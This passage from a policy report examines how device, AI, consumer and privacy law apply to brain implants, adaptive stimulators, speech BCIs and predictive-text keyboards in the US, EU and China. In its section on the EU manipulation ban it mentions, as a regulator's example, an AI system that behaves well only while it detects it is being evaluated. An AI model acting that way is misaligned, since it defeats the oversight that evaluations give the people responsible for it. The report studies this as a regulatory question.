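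Newsroom America notes that some of the guidelines are vague and that a small group developed them. People who join a coalition are also likely to be more confident and better connected than other users, and those who can't easily take part in an online discussion may have different priorities. Jennifer Chandler, one of the academics involved, calls the document "version one". The BCI Pioneers Coalition wants it to lead to a binding code of practice, and in the meantime asks research teams to turn the recommendations into written, funded plans. The funding matters most for maintenance. A promise to look after the Australian woman's implant could not have been kept after the company ran out of money, unless somebody else had been holding the funds.

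## Medical-device rules and the precedents they offer

The BCI Pioneers Coalition can only ask companies to adopt its safeguards. A regulator can require them before a product is sold, but only if the product is legally a medical device.

### Why a phone keyboard isn't a medical device

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker intends it to do. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA continues to ease regulatory hurdles for wearable health products*, US law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or "to affect the structure or any function of the body". A phone's keyboard, for example, suggests words to everyone who types, but its maker doesn't offer it as a treatment for any condition.

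A company that puts a language model into a speech aid for people who can't speak is selling a medical device. US regulations classify the aid as a powered communication system, in the middle of three risk classes, but let companies sell it without prior FDA review. If the model is part of a brain implant, the company needs full FDA approval, largely because implanting the device requires opening the skull.

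The class therefore depends on medical claims and physical risk, not on how much the software influences its user. A woman who uses eye tracking to type on an ordinary tablet may take most of her words from the keyboard's suggestions, but the keyboard still isn't a medical device.

Wellness headbands are close to the boundary of what the FDA regulates as medical devices. The FDA updated its policy on general wellness products in January 2026, and Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* summarises it. Low-risk software that encourages a healthy lifestyle isn't a device if its purpose is unrelated to disease. For similar low-risk hardware, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules. A headband that records EEG and helps its wearer relax would probably qualify, unless the company advertised it for an anxiety disorder. A headband that sends current through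 the skull probably wouldn't qualify. The 2019 version of the policy gave a brain stimulator sold to improve memory as an example of a product that isn't low-risk.

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive brain stimulator | Class III (highest risk) | Class III (highest risk) |
| Cochlear implant | Class III | Class III |
| Implanted speech BCI | Experimental; class III unless the FDA decides otherwise | Class III |
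| Speech aid with predictive text | Class II, no review before sale | Usually class I |
| Predictive text on a phone | Not a device | Not a device |
| Headband that reads EEG for relaxation | Usually no FDA review | Not a device |
| Headband that stimulates the brain for non-medical purposes | Probably too risky for the wellness policy | Class III, despite having no medical purpose |

### What an implant has to prove

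In the United States, a new type of device starts in class III whatever its risk. A company that wants to sell a new brain implant usually goes through four steps:

1. It gets an investigational device exemption, which allows it to test an unapproved device in people.
2. It runs a small feasibility study and then a larger pivotal trial.
3. It applies for premarket approval, for which it must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use.
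4. After approval, it reports injuries and malfunctions, and asks permission for changes that could affect safety or effectiveness.

In 2021, FDA published *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation*, which gives advice on the first two steps. The advice isn't binding, and the agency describes it as initial thinking. FDA recommends testing devices at home, following participants for at least a year, and including algorithm updates in the risk analysis. It also suggests enrolling only people with a caregiver who can check every day for wound problems and changes in behaviour.

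That daily check is the closest the FDA comes to asking whether a BCI has changed its user, but it is a condition for joining the trial, not an outcome the company must report. The FDA suggests measuring adverse events, effectiveness (using measures the company must justify), and patients' own reports. None of these outcomes concerns authorship or the sense of agency. A company could follow the advice and measure a speech BCI only by its word error rate, without checking how often the device reversed the user's meaning.

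Some of the FDA's suggested entry criteria for trials would exclude the people who most need a speech BCI. The agency suggests that participants be able to communicate by voice or by typing on a computer, and that companies consider excluding anyone who relies on a ventilator, as many people with advanced ALS do. The FDA lets companies argue for different criteria, and for a speech BCI they should. But the communication criterion is scientifically useful, because participants who can communicate without the device can report its mistakes without relying on it.

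### Oxygen, anaesthesia and beta rhythms

Engineers who build ventilators already have to work with proxies. A ventilator for newborns should control the oxygen in their arterial blood, but it can't keep taking blood samples, so it relies on a sensor that estimates oxygen from outside the body. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers to measure how closely such an estimate tracks the actual value in the patients who will use the device. It also advises them to identify where the device will use a single measurement but a doctor would assess the whole patient.

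An adaptive stimulator is a clear example, because the beta rhythm is only a rough guide to a patient's symptoms and a worse guide to mood.

Other parts of the guidance address faults that have already occurred in adaptive stimulation. The FDA recommends warning users when a device stays at its maximum output for longer than expected, which could reveal stuck settings like those in the Berlin study. It also recommends displaying how much treatment the device has delivered, because a device that keeps a measurement steady can hide a patient's decline. The Dutch patient's range of usable settings was narrowing, and a graph of rising current could have warned his doctors before he became manic.

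The comparison with oxygen is weaker when someone doubts the sensor. A doctor can check the oxygen estimate against a blood sample, and a neurologist can check a beta signal by testing the patient's stiffness. A psychiatrist who doubts a mood signal has to ask the patient, and the stimulation current may already have altered the patient's answer.

The FDA's advice mainly covers equipment such as anaesthesia machines, where a clinician can take over. The agency notes that parts of it may apply to implanted neurostimulators, but that long-term use can raise further issues. For controllers that use machine learning, the agency gives no specific design recommendations, but it asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training, and to show that the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device.

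### Automated insulin dosing

Many people with type 1 diabetes already use a device that adjusts their treatment automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. In December 2019, the FDA put the first interoperable controller of this kind, from Tandem Diabetes Care, in class II. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists the "special controls", or conditions, that such controllers must meet. Later manufacturers can use a faster route to market if they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

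Several of these conditions would suit a neural prosthesis:

| Condition for an insulin controller | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|
| Treatment stays safe when a connected device stops communicating | A stimulator returns to a constant current the patient has already tried |
| Glucose readings come only from sensors that meet their own standard | The manufacturer tests separately how well the brain signal follows the symptom |
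| The controller records commands, faults, alarms and lost connections | A speech BCI also records which words its language model changed |
| Manufacturers of connected devices agree who investigates complaints | An implant maker and a chatbot supplier agree who investigates a wrong sentence |
| The label warns against use in children unless data show that it is safe | Makers of cochlear implants test automatic settings in children |

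The Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, shows how the first condition works. The FDA cleared a version of its algorithm in December 2025 (FDA, 2025). According to a summary reproduced by Innolitics, the wearer gets no more than a preset background dose after 20 minutes without sensor data. The wearer can also turn the algorithm off and control the pump manually.

The man who blogged about his Parkinson's disease had no such protection when his stimulator lost his beta signal. A fallback to his old constant current would have spared him weeks of poor treatment. But an insulin controller can detect when its sensor has stopped sending readings, whereas a lost beta signal can look the same as the signal from a well-treated brain. A stimulator would need a separate test of signal quality to trigger the fallback.

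Before exercise, Omnipod wearers can also select a setting that reduces insulin and temporarily sets a glucose target of 150 milligrams per decilitre. A similar setting could have let the woman at the funeral stop her stimulator from treating her sadness for a few days. She would have had to think of it beforehand, as people with diabetes do before a run.

Some people with diabetes built their own automated insulin-delivery systems before companies sold them, connecting pumps and sensors to open-source software and sharing the designs online. In 2019, the FDA warned about unauthorised combinations of devices after a patient received too much insulin. However, in a 2022 trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Burnside and colleagues compared an open-source system with an ordinary pump and sensor in 97 people. Those using the open-source system spent about 14 percentage points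 more of their time in the target glucose range. In January 2023, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, which grew out of one of the patients' designs.

Those patients could judge their own software because blood glucose has an agreed target and can be measured independently. Most clinicians aim for 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre for most of the day. Anyone who distrusts the sensor can prick a finger and get a reading that the algorithm hasn't influenced. If very low glucose clouds the patient's judgement, a relative can read the meter.

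Mood has no such target, since nobody can say what score on a sadness scale is right for someone at a friend's funeral. It is measured mainly by the patient's own report, which a stimulator can change. The target for a speech BCI is what the speaker meant, which only she knows. The target for a hearing device that follows attention is what the wearer wants to hear, which may not be the voice she is listening to at the moment.

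The insulin precedent therefore applies well to tremor stimulators but poorly to depression stimulators. Speech and hearing devices fall in between, because researchers can supply the missing target in a laboratory but not in the user's home.

### Software that changes after approval

Casey Harrell's decoder can change several times a day, which is too often for anyone to submit each version to a regulator. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. The FDA's guidance on plans for AI software asks for three parts:

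- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The changes can be automatic and can differ between patients. Harrell's team already follows something like the second part, since it replaces a decoder only if the new one does better on sentences held back from training.

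However, a plan's value depends on its test. An insulin company could require every new version to keep test patients in the target range for at least as long as the old one. Harrell's test relies on sentences he has approved, so a new version could pass by repeating mistakes he had let through. A plan for a speech BCI should therefore also require each version to pass a regular test on prompted sentences.

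If the plan for a depression stimulator allowed any change that raised the patient's mood ratings, it would permit in advance changes that caused euphoria like patient X's. A regulator could allow automatic changes that save battery power or filter out heartbeats, but require a psychiatrist's consent for any change in when or where the device stimulates.

If a device uses another company's language model, an update to that model may suddenly change every user's suggested replies, even though the implant maker has changed nothing. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices already recommends that manufacturers watch for changes in third-party components and check whether the device still meets its specification. An implant maker could do this more easily if its contract let it keep the old model until it had tested the new one.

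### A pacemaker update and the problem of attackers

In August 2017, the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical, in the United States because someone nearby with the right equipment could have drained the battery or changed the pacing. Nobody had reported an attack. Patients kept their implants and went to a clinic for a software update that took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute.

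The update had its own risks, and the attack it was meant to prevent had never happened. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated that 0.161% of devices would fail to complete the update and go back to their previous software, and that 0.003% would stop working completely. If every patient had accepted, about 750 pacemakers would have gone back to their previous software and 14 would have stopped working. The FDA advised patients to discuss the choice with their doctors and did not recommend removing the devices.

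Under section 524B of the US federal device law, makers of devices that can connect to the internet must now supply updates, give the FDA a list of the devices' software components, and plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses. *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sirbu, Morley and colleagues, 2025) includes this section among the rules that apply to high-risk implants.

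Sirbu and colleagues recommend that brain implants accept wireless updates for at least 12 to 15 years, and that a failed update never leave a patient needing surgery. These recommendations are harder to meet for brain implants than for chest implants. Sirbu and colleagues note that brain tissue can tolerate only about one degree of heating, which limits an implant's power to tens of milliwatts. Encryption and spare capacity for future updates would have to share that power with the decoder.

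A brain implant may also lack a safe backup mode. Almost anyone can manage for three minutes with a pacemaker set to 67 beats a minute, but no standard stimulation current suits every patient with depression, and a speech BCI in backup mode might offer only a few fixed commands. Attacks would also be harder to notice. A drained battery or a strange heartbeat is physical evidence, but if an intruder raised a woman's mood slightly every week, she and her psychiatrist might think she was recovering.

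### Europe's rules for stimulators and AI

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also defines a medical device by its maker's intended purpose, and the purposes it lists include compensating for a disability. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess the riskier devices. Europe is stricter than the United States about closed-loop devices. If a treatment device makes its own measurements and these largely determine the treatment, it belongs in class III, the highest class. An automated insulin system is therefore in the highest class in Europe but not in the United States.

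The regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose. These include brain stimulators, such as those sold to gamers, that send electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. The European Commission put these stimulators in class III in 2022. Detailed requirements have applied since June 2023, with transition periods for some products already on sale.

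This is a useful precedent because it depends on what a product does to the brain, whatever the company claims. But it applies only when a current or field crosses the skull, so it doesn't cover a headband that only records, or software that changes people's opinions by suggesting words.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in devices that need a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, explain how to use the system, and let a person oversee and stop it. If the system keeps learning after sale, they will also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort what it learns next. Harrell's decoder carries this risk when it learns from sentences it helped to produce.

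As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The following month, it proposed applying the duties to medical devices mainly through device law. Under either timetable, makers of neural prostheses do not have to meet them in December 2026.

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties may not apply to today's adaptive stimulators. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and a stimulator that compares a brain rhythm with two thresholds set by a clinician fits that description. Medical-device law would still apply to it.

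### China's rules for brain-computer interfaces

China approved the NEO implant in March 2026 and published rules for classifying BCIs on 30 June. Wang (2026), in *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*, reports that the rules define a medical BCI as one that measures signals from the central nervous system, decodes them in real time, and lets the patient interact with an external device or receive closed-loop feedback. Products without a medical purpose must be marked "not for medical purposes" and can't claim medical effects.

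China puts every implanted BCI in class III, along with most non-invasive ones. Non-invasive devices that help stroke patients relearn limb movements can be in class II, but only if they contain no AI. Cisema's *China Releases First Regulatory Guidance for Brain-Computer Interface Medical Devices* explains that the regulator was concerned an algorithm could misread a patient's intention and cause an injury.

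China's rules treat a misread intention as a safety risk in its own right, which few other device rules do. The concern is physical injury, though, so a wrong sentence from a speech decoder might not count if it injures no one. The rules could also backfire by giving companies that want the easier regulatory route a reason to keep an older decoder without AI, even if it misreads patients more often.

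The rules exclude devices that only stimulate, such as conventional cochlear implants. China Briefing interprets this as exempting such products from device regulation entirely, whereas Cisema says only that this guidance does not cover them. Cisema's reading is much more plausible, since a cochlear implant is still a surgical implant that treats deafness.

China is also writing technical standards. The first defines terms and took effect in January 2026, according to TechNode's *China issues first industry standard for brain-computer interface medical devices* (2025). Another sets out how to test whether a closed-loop implanted stimulator senses and responds correctly. A stimulator that responds to its patient's heartbeat instead of brain activity could perhaps pass such a test, because engineers choose the test signals and may not include a heartbeat.

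The newest standard, for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces, sets quality requirements for the EEG recordings that manufacturers use to develop and check algorithms, according to Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). It covers how manufacturers collect, label, store and give access to the data, and takes effect on 1 September 2027. TechNode's *China issues first AI-plus-brain-computer interface medical-device standard* (2026) gives its number as YY/T 2029–2026, where the T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory.

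Better data would help with some of the problems that Bindra found in EEG decoders, whose accuracy fell sharply when channels dropped out. Labels are a harder problem. When researchers ask a stroke patient to imagine moving his left hand, they can use the instruction as the label, but in free conversation only the speaker can provide one. The standard also concerns EEG, so it may not apply to recordings from electrodes inside the brain, such as Harrell's.

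### What a useful explanation would show

Regulators increasingly expect manufacturers to explain what their AI does, but few developers of neurotechnology do so. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, cite a review in which only about 9% of studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology used any method of explanation. They argue that regulators need documents that trace how the model works, neurologists need to see how brain signals relate to symptoms, and patients need a short reason that helps them decide whether to consent.

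One proposal is a dashboard for a research stimulator made by Medtronic. It would show the clinician the recorded brain signal, the patient's activity and the current settings beside the AI's recommendation, with the evidence for that recommendation and its possible side effects. The proposal illustrates the dashboard with invented data, so nobody knows yet whether it would improve a clinician's decisions.

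The raw signal may be the most valuable part. Many explanation methods score how much each input contributed to a decision. For the Swiss tennis player whose stimulator responded to his heart, such a score would have correctly identified beta-range power as the cause. A clinician could have concluded from this that the device was working, but the live recording showed the heartbeat.

A speech BCI could give its user a simpler explanation by underlining any word where the language model's prediction overrode the decoded sounds. If the screen showed "I can come on Friday" with "can" underlined, the user would know to check that word. The device would need to underline sparingly, because a tired user will ignore a screen full of marks.

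The law gives some companies more reason than others to explain how their AI works. In the United States, some software that advises clinicians can avoid device regulation. Faegre Drinker's *Key updates in FDA's 2026 general wellness and clinical decision support software* warns that the FDA is more likely to treat such software as a device if clinicians can't see how it works. This gives implant makers no incentive, because an implant is a device anyway. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, such as those about jobs or credit, but that right doesn't extend to medical devices.

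### Support after the manufacturer has gone

Approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain a device, as Second Sight's customers and the Australian woman with the seizure implant found out. The manufacturer is responsible for fixing software and investigating complaints, so those duties do little to protect patients once it has closed.

Europe has a partial remedy. Since January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to stop supplying a device must normally give six months' notice if stopping could cause serious harm. The notice gives patients and clinics some time, but the rule does not fund repairs, and it concerns the supply of devices more than the care of people who already have one.

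Sirbu and colleagues recommend designing implants to work with common wireless technology. They blame part of the trouble with the Australian woman's type of implant on a custom handheld unit that only one company supplied. A standard connection would make it easier for another company to take over, but it wouldn't keep a speech BCI's software running in the meantime.

Some of the early insulin systems that patients built themselves depended on older Medtronic pumps that accepted wireless commands from unauthorised equipment. In 2019, Medtronic recalled pumps with this weakness because an attacker could also have used it. A brain implant that was well secured against attackers would also shut out an engineer trying to repair it after its maker had gone out of business.

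A manufacturer could leave its software and security keys with a trustee, who would release them to a qualified successor if the company closed. The trustee could also hold money for maintaining or removing the devices. Regulators could make both arrangements a condition of sale. In the United States, however, a compulsory fund would probably need a new law, because the FDA's approval decisions concern safety and effectiveness.

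## Laws on manipulation and brain data

Laws on manipulation, advertising and privacy apply both to approved implants and to products that aren't medical devices, such as a phone keyboard. These laws could in principle apply to a device that works exactly as specified but steers its user, a problem that medical device rules mostly don't cover.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including manipulation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the ban on manipulation stayed in force. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the amendments postponed only duties that had not yet taken effect,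 including those for AI in medical devices.

A regulator has to establish three things about an AI system that someone sells or uses in the EU:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion.** The aim or effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
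3. **Harm.** That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, although the word "purposefully" in the ban suggests that somebody must have planned the manipulation. The Commission cites the 2023 paper on AI manipulation by Carroll and colleagues. It excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions. Its examples of deception include a system that recognises when it is being evaluated and behaves well only until the evaluation ends.

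The ban also covers techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist, according to *Recital 29*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban.

For the second element, regulators would normally consider how the technique affects an average member of the group it targets. The Commission lets them consider a particular person instead when the manipulation is highly personalised, which suits a device that has adapted to one user over months. Regulators have to prove only that the system was likely to change a decision, not that one changed.

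Recital 29 of the EU AI Act lists machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make manipulation easier. The European Commission's example is a game that players control with a headset that reads brain activity. The game secretly trains their brains to reveal private information, such as bank details. In *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, legal scholar Elizalde Carranza finds this example confusing, because the Act's ban on manipulation concerns changes in behaviour and the harm here comes from extracting information. He concludes that the ban can apply to devices that stimulate the brain but not to those that only record from it.

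### A stimulator that lifts mood

Suppose a company sells a self-learning stimulator like patient X's in Europe. It treats her depression, then makes her euphoric, and she gives away her savings.

Brain stimulation does not obviously meet the first element. Subliminal techniques usually involve something the brain perceives without the person noticing, such as an image that flashes past too quickly, but Elizalde Carranza points out that brain stimulation bypasses perception altogether. He still thinks it fits the subliminal category best, because it works below awareness and doesn't try to persuade or trick anyone. Otherwise, the law would ban a hidden image but allow an electric current with the same effect.

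The other two elements are easier to establish. X made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and it cost her a great deal of money. The law doesn't require that the company intended the harm. Recital 29 allows for outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee, but the company could hardly call euphoria from stimulating the brain's reward circuits unforeseeable, because doctors have described it in earlier patients.

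Its best defence would be that X was receiving medical treatment. Under Recital 29, the ban should not affect lawful treatment that follows medical standards, "for example explicit consent". The Commission accepts that even subliminal techniques may be lawful in treating mental illness. X consented to an adaptive treatment for depression but not to euphoria, and a court would have to decide which fact matters more. It would probably examine what her doctors had told her and whether anyone was monitoring the device. Because the defence depends partly on consent, companies have an incentive to write very broad consent forms. Elizalde Carranza adds that it is unclear whether the exception covers involuntary treatment.

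The woman who couldn't grieve at the funeral would have a much weaker case. The Commission treats brief, reversible effects as less serious, so one afternoon without sadness is unlikely to count as significant harm. But Recital 29 includes harms that build up over time, so her case might be stronger if the device had blunted her emotions for years.

A company that sold mood stimulation to healthy people couldn't use the medical exception, but it could still argue that they had consented. The Commission says that a system using subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if its users understand this and freely agree to it. By the same reasoning, a person could agree to a machine that makes them more cheerful. It is harder to say how long that agreement should last once the machine has started to affect their judgement.

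### A keyboard with a political slant

Suppose a keyboard's suggestions favour one political party because of the text its language model was trained on, and nobody at the company has noticed.

The Commission's description of subliminal techniques is broader than the ordinary sense and includes influence whose workings or effects a person doesn't notice, so it may cover suggestions that are visible. One of its examples is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. This resembles the finding by Bhat and colleagues, in their study of reactive writing, that suggestions displaced writers' own ideas. But an unintended slant would probably count as incidental, although a company that had measured the slant and ignored it would have a weaker defence.

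The evidence of distortion is modest. The Commission counts forming opinions as part of decision-making but requires a substantial loss of the ability to decide freely. The experiments on writing suggestions found fairly small shifts in opinion and didn't measure whether anyone voted differently.

The case would almost certainly fail on the requirement of significant harm. The Commission's main categories of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. It recognises that these can combine with wider harm to society, but requires the effects on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case". A slant that moved one voter in a thousand could decide a close election without significantly harming anyone it influenced.

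This limit is defensible, because every language model has some slant and a ban with such large fines should not cover all of them. But it leaves little protection against the kind of influence that has the best experimental evidence.

Article 5 also prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. This ban doesn't require an impaired ability to make informed decisions, so it may better suit the case of the woman who types with her eyes, but only if the software makes use of her disability rather than merely affecting her more than other people. If it learned that she accepts almost anything when she is tired, and then offered her phrases that led her into ruinous purchases, there would be a strong case against it. The Commission lists AI-enabled prosthetics among the systems that normally help disabled people and fall outside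 the ban.

Neither ban deals well with a speech BCI that turns a woman's "can't" into "can". The device misreports her decision to somebody else without changing it. Both bans concern distorted behaviour, so a regulator would have to argue that changing her words distorts her behaviour.

Under EU consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to affect a consumer's decision about a purchase or similar transaction, whether or not they cause significant harm. It could apply if the keyboard's maker falsely advertised its suggestions as neutral, because people might choose the keyboard for that reason, but it wouldn't apply merely because the suggestions changed someone's mind about fracking.

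### What a US regulator would have to prove

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The main federal law that applies to writing tools is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 and has to prove different things depending on whether it alleges unfairness or deception.

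| Deceptive practice | Unfair practice |
|---|---|
| The company made a claim, left something out or did something likely to mislead | The practice causes substantial injury, or is likely to |
| It would mislead consumers who were acting reasonably | Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury |
| It matters to their choices, such as whether to buy the product | Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury |

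Neither route normally requires proof that the company meant to mislead or injure anyone. False claims are the easiest to challenge. If a company advertised that its speech device "says exactly what you mean", the FTC could run the same brain signals through the device with different levels of assistance, as Nagarajan suggests, and show where the software changed the message.

A keyboard with slanted output is harder to challenge if its maker never promised neutrality. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy under which such a promise could be implied. The FTC reasons that people expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company may be deceiving people if it distorts a system's output for undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal follows an executive order by President Trump aimed partly at state AI laws, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The FTC argues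 that a company could be liable even if it changed its system's output to comply with such a law.

The proposal would do little about an accidental slant. According to Steptoe, another law firm, it concerns companies that intentionally steer a system away from what consumers reasonably expect. The keyboard's maker did not intend the slant. If an employee reported it and managers decided to keep it, the slant would become intentional, but the FTC would still have to show that users expected something else.

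Disclosure is also a weak remedy. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by clearly disclosing its system's aims. This serves the purpose of deception law, which is to ensure that people know what they are buying. But in Williams-Ceci's experiments, warning people about bias did not reduce its effect, so a company could comply fully and still have the same influence.

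Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". They want the FTC to return to ordinary consumer protection. Their objection is strong for political slant, because an official whose superiors have their own political interests would have to decide which suggestions about the death penalty are neutral. It is much weaker when the company has made a claim that anyone can test, such as that its suggestions come only from the user's own writing.

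The FTC could instead argue that the slant is unfair, but a small change of opinion is unlikely to count as substantial injury, which usually means lost money or a risk to health. The injury must also be one that customers can't reasonably avoid. Most people can avoid a keyboard's influence by turning off the suggestions, but someone who could write only a few words a minute without them can't reasonably do that. The same software could therefore be unfair to some customers but not others.

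Consumers can't sue under Section 5 themselves. Many states have similar laws that allow private lawsuits, but a person who doesn't know that the software has influenced her has no reason to sue.

### Laws on brain data

Legislators have paid more attention to companies' use of brain data than to their ability to influence the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator, later bought an EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv and took the company to court.

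José Muñoz, a Harvard researcher who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, describes the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Girardi had chosen the free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after users deleted their accounts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share Girardi's for purposes he had not specifically approved. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court became the first court to rule that a company had violated a person's constitutional rights by failing to protect his brain data.

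Emotiv's headset only recorded Girardi's brain activity, so the judges didn't have to decide what the constitution requires of a device that alters brain activity. The constitution's wording is broad enough to include stimulation, but it leaves the details to later laws. Most measures adopted elsewhere also concern data.

| Measure | What it covers | What it does about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado law, in force since 2024 | Nervous-system data used to identify people; companies need consent | Nothing directly |
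| California law, in force since 2025 | Nervous-system data, but not what a company infers from other data; consumers can limit some uses | Nothing directly |
| Montana law, in force since 2025 | Data from neurotechnology; companies need consent to collect and share it | Nothing directly |
| Connecticut law, in force since July 2026 | Data from the central nervous system; companies need consent | Nothing directly |
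| MIND Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 | Would order the FTC to study neural and related data | Manipulation is among the risks to study |
| UNESCO recommendation, adopted in 2025 | Ethical standards for neurotechnology, which don't bind governments | Calls for rules on products that influence behaviour or encourage addiction |

The state laws protect fewer users of prostheses than their titles suggest. They mostly apply to consumer products like Girardi's headset. They generally exempt medical records that federal privacy rules already cover, as well as much clinical research, so they would have little effect on a hospital's recordings from a stimulator. None of them counts a keyboard's log of accepted suggestions as neural data, even though the log may reveal more about how to influence the user than an hour of EEG.

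Privacy rules can still limit influence indirectly. Software can't adapt to signals it isn't allowed to collect, and a user who refuses to share her recordings makes it harder for a company to learn what lifts her mood. But an adaptive device needs those signals to work. Once she agrees to their use for "improving the service", privacy law does little to control whether the company uses them to improve her treatment or only to raise her ratings of the service.

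Privacy protections can also make influence harder to detect. An auditor checking whether a speech device's output has become blander needs years of its user's sentences, which a company that deletes data promptly won't have. The best solution may be to let the user keep the log and decide who sees it, which is close to what the BCI Pioneers Coalition requests.

### Governing the whole system

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argued on 8 September 2026 that data rules are too narrow. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers what the group calls neuro-AI infrastructures, which include the devices, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions through which companies collect brain data and use it to run AI products.

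The group looks beyond data because of closed-loop systems, which infer a person's mental state, adapt to it and measure the response. Such a system can shape how that person thinks even if every transfer of data is lawful. In its statement, the group acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed, and asks for rules proportionate to both what exists now and what may plausibly follow.

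ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises its five recommendations:

- stronger protection for brain data and for anything a company infers from it
- responsible development of brain foundation models
- protection from disproportionate control when others use brain data in important decisions
- European public bodies with the capacity to oversee these systems
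- a review of whether existing EU law is adequate

Protecting inferences would close a gap, because a company could otherwise delete a recording and keep its conclusion that the user gives in easily when tired. The second recommendation responds to a change in how developers use brain data. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, note that researchers historically collected such data under tight clinical and research rules, but developers can reuse a foundation model for many other purposes. A patient who gave her recordings to an epilepsy study may not have expected them to help train a product that monitors drivers.

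Looking at the whole system also suits devices with several suppliers. When Bradford Smith answers a question using Neuralink's implant and a reply drafted by Grok, a rule that covers only the implant does not apply to the AI that drafts the reply. The weakness is that no particular person or company may end up responsible for an "infrastructure". The proposed review would be more useful if it tested the law on specific cases, such as a mood stimulator whose patient signed a vague consent form.

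RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, reach a similar conclusion in *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, released on 2 November 2026. The report concerns devices that would give healthy people abilities beyond the normal human range. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), the researchers interviewed nine experts and company staff, then tested seven scenarios at a workshop. They found that no brain-computer interface on sale had convincingly shown such an ability in real-world conditions.

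One proposal is to regulate each use of a device instead of the device itself, because the same headset can treat one person and enhance another's abilities. For each use, a regulator would ask which ability it affects, who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether people are really free to refuse. The proposal also includes making the effects reversible and holding companies responsible throughout the device's life.

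The report is about healthy users, but its question about refusal is also worth asking about prostheses. An office worker may lose a promotion for declining a concentration headband, while a person who declines the language model in a speech BCI may lose the ability to hold a conversation. A law against coercion would not help her, because nobody is coercing her, and what she needs is a version of the device that still works with less assistance.

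Nexithon objects that the report plans for products that don't exist, while employers in aviation and mining are already trying out BCIs that monitor fatigue. Some legislators have started by regulating workplace uses. From January 2027, California will bar employers from using AI-enabled workplace tools to collect workers' neural data, with exceptions for safety and some defence and aerospace work.

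### Are new rights needed?

Since 2017, some scientists and lawyers have argued that existing human rights don't adequately protect the mind and have proposed new "neurorights", such as mental privacy and freedom from unwanted changes to one's brain activity. Chile's amendment came out of this campaign. In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues also call for a comprehensive legal framework and criticize the EU for funding BCI research with limited attention to its ethics.

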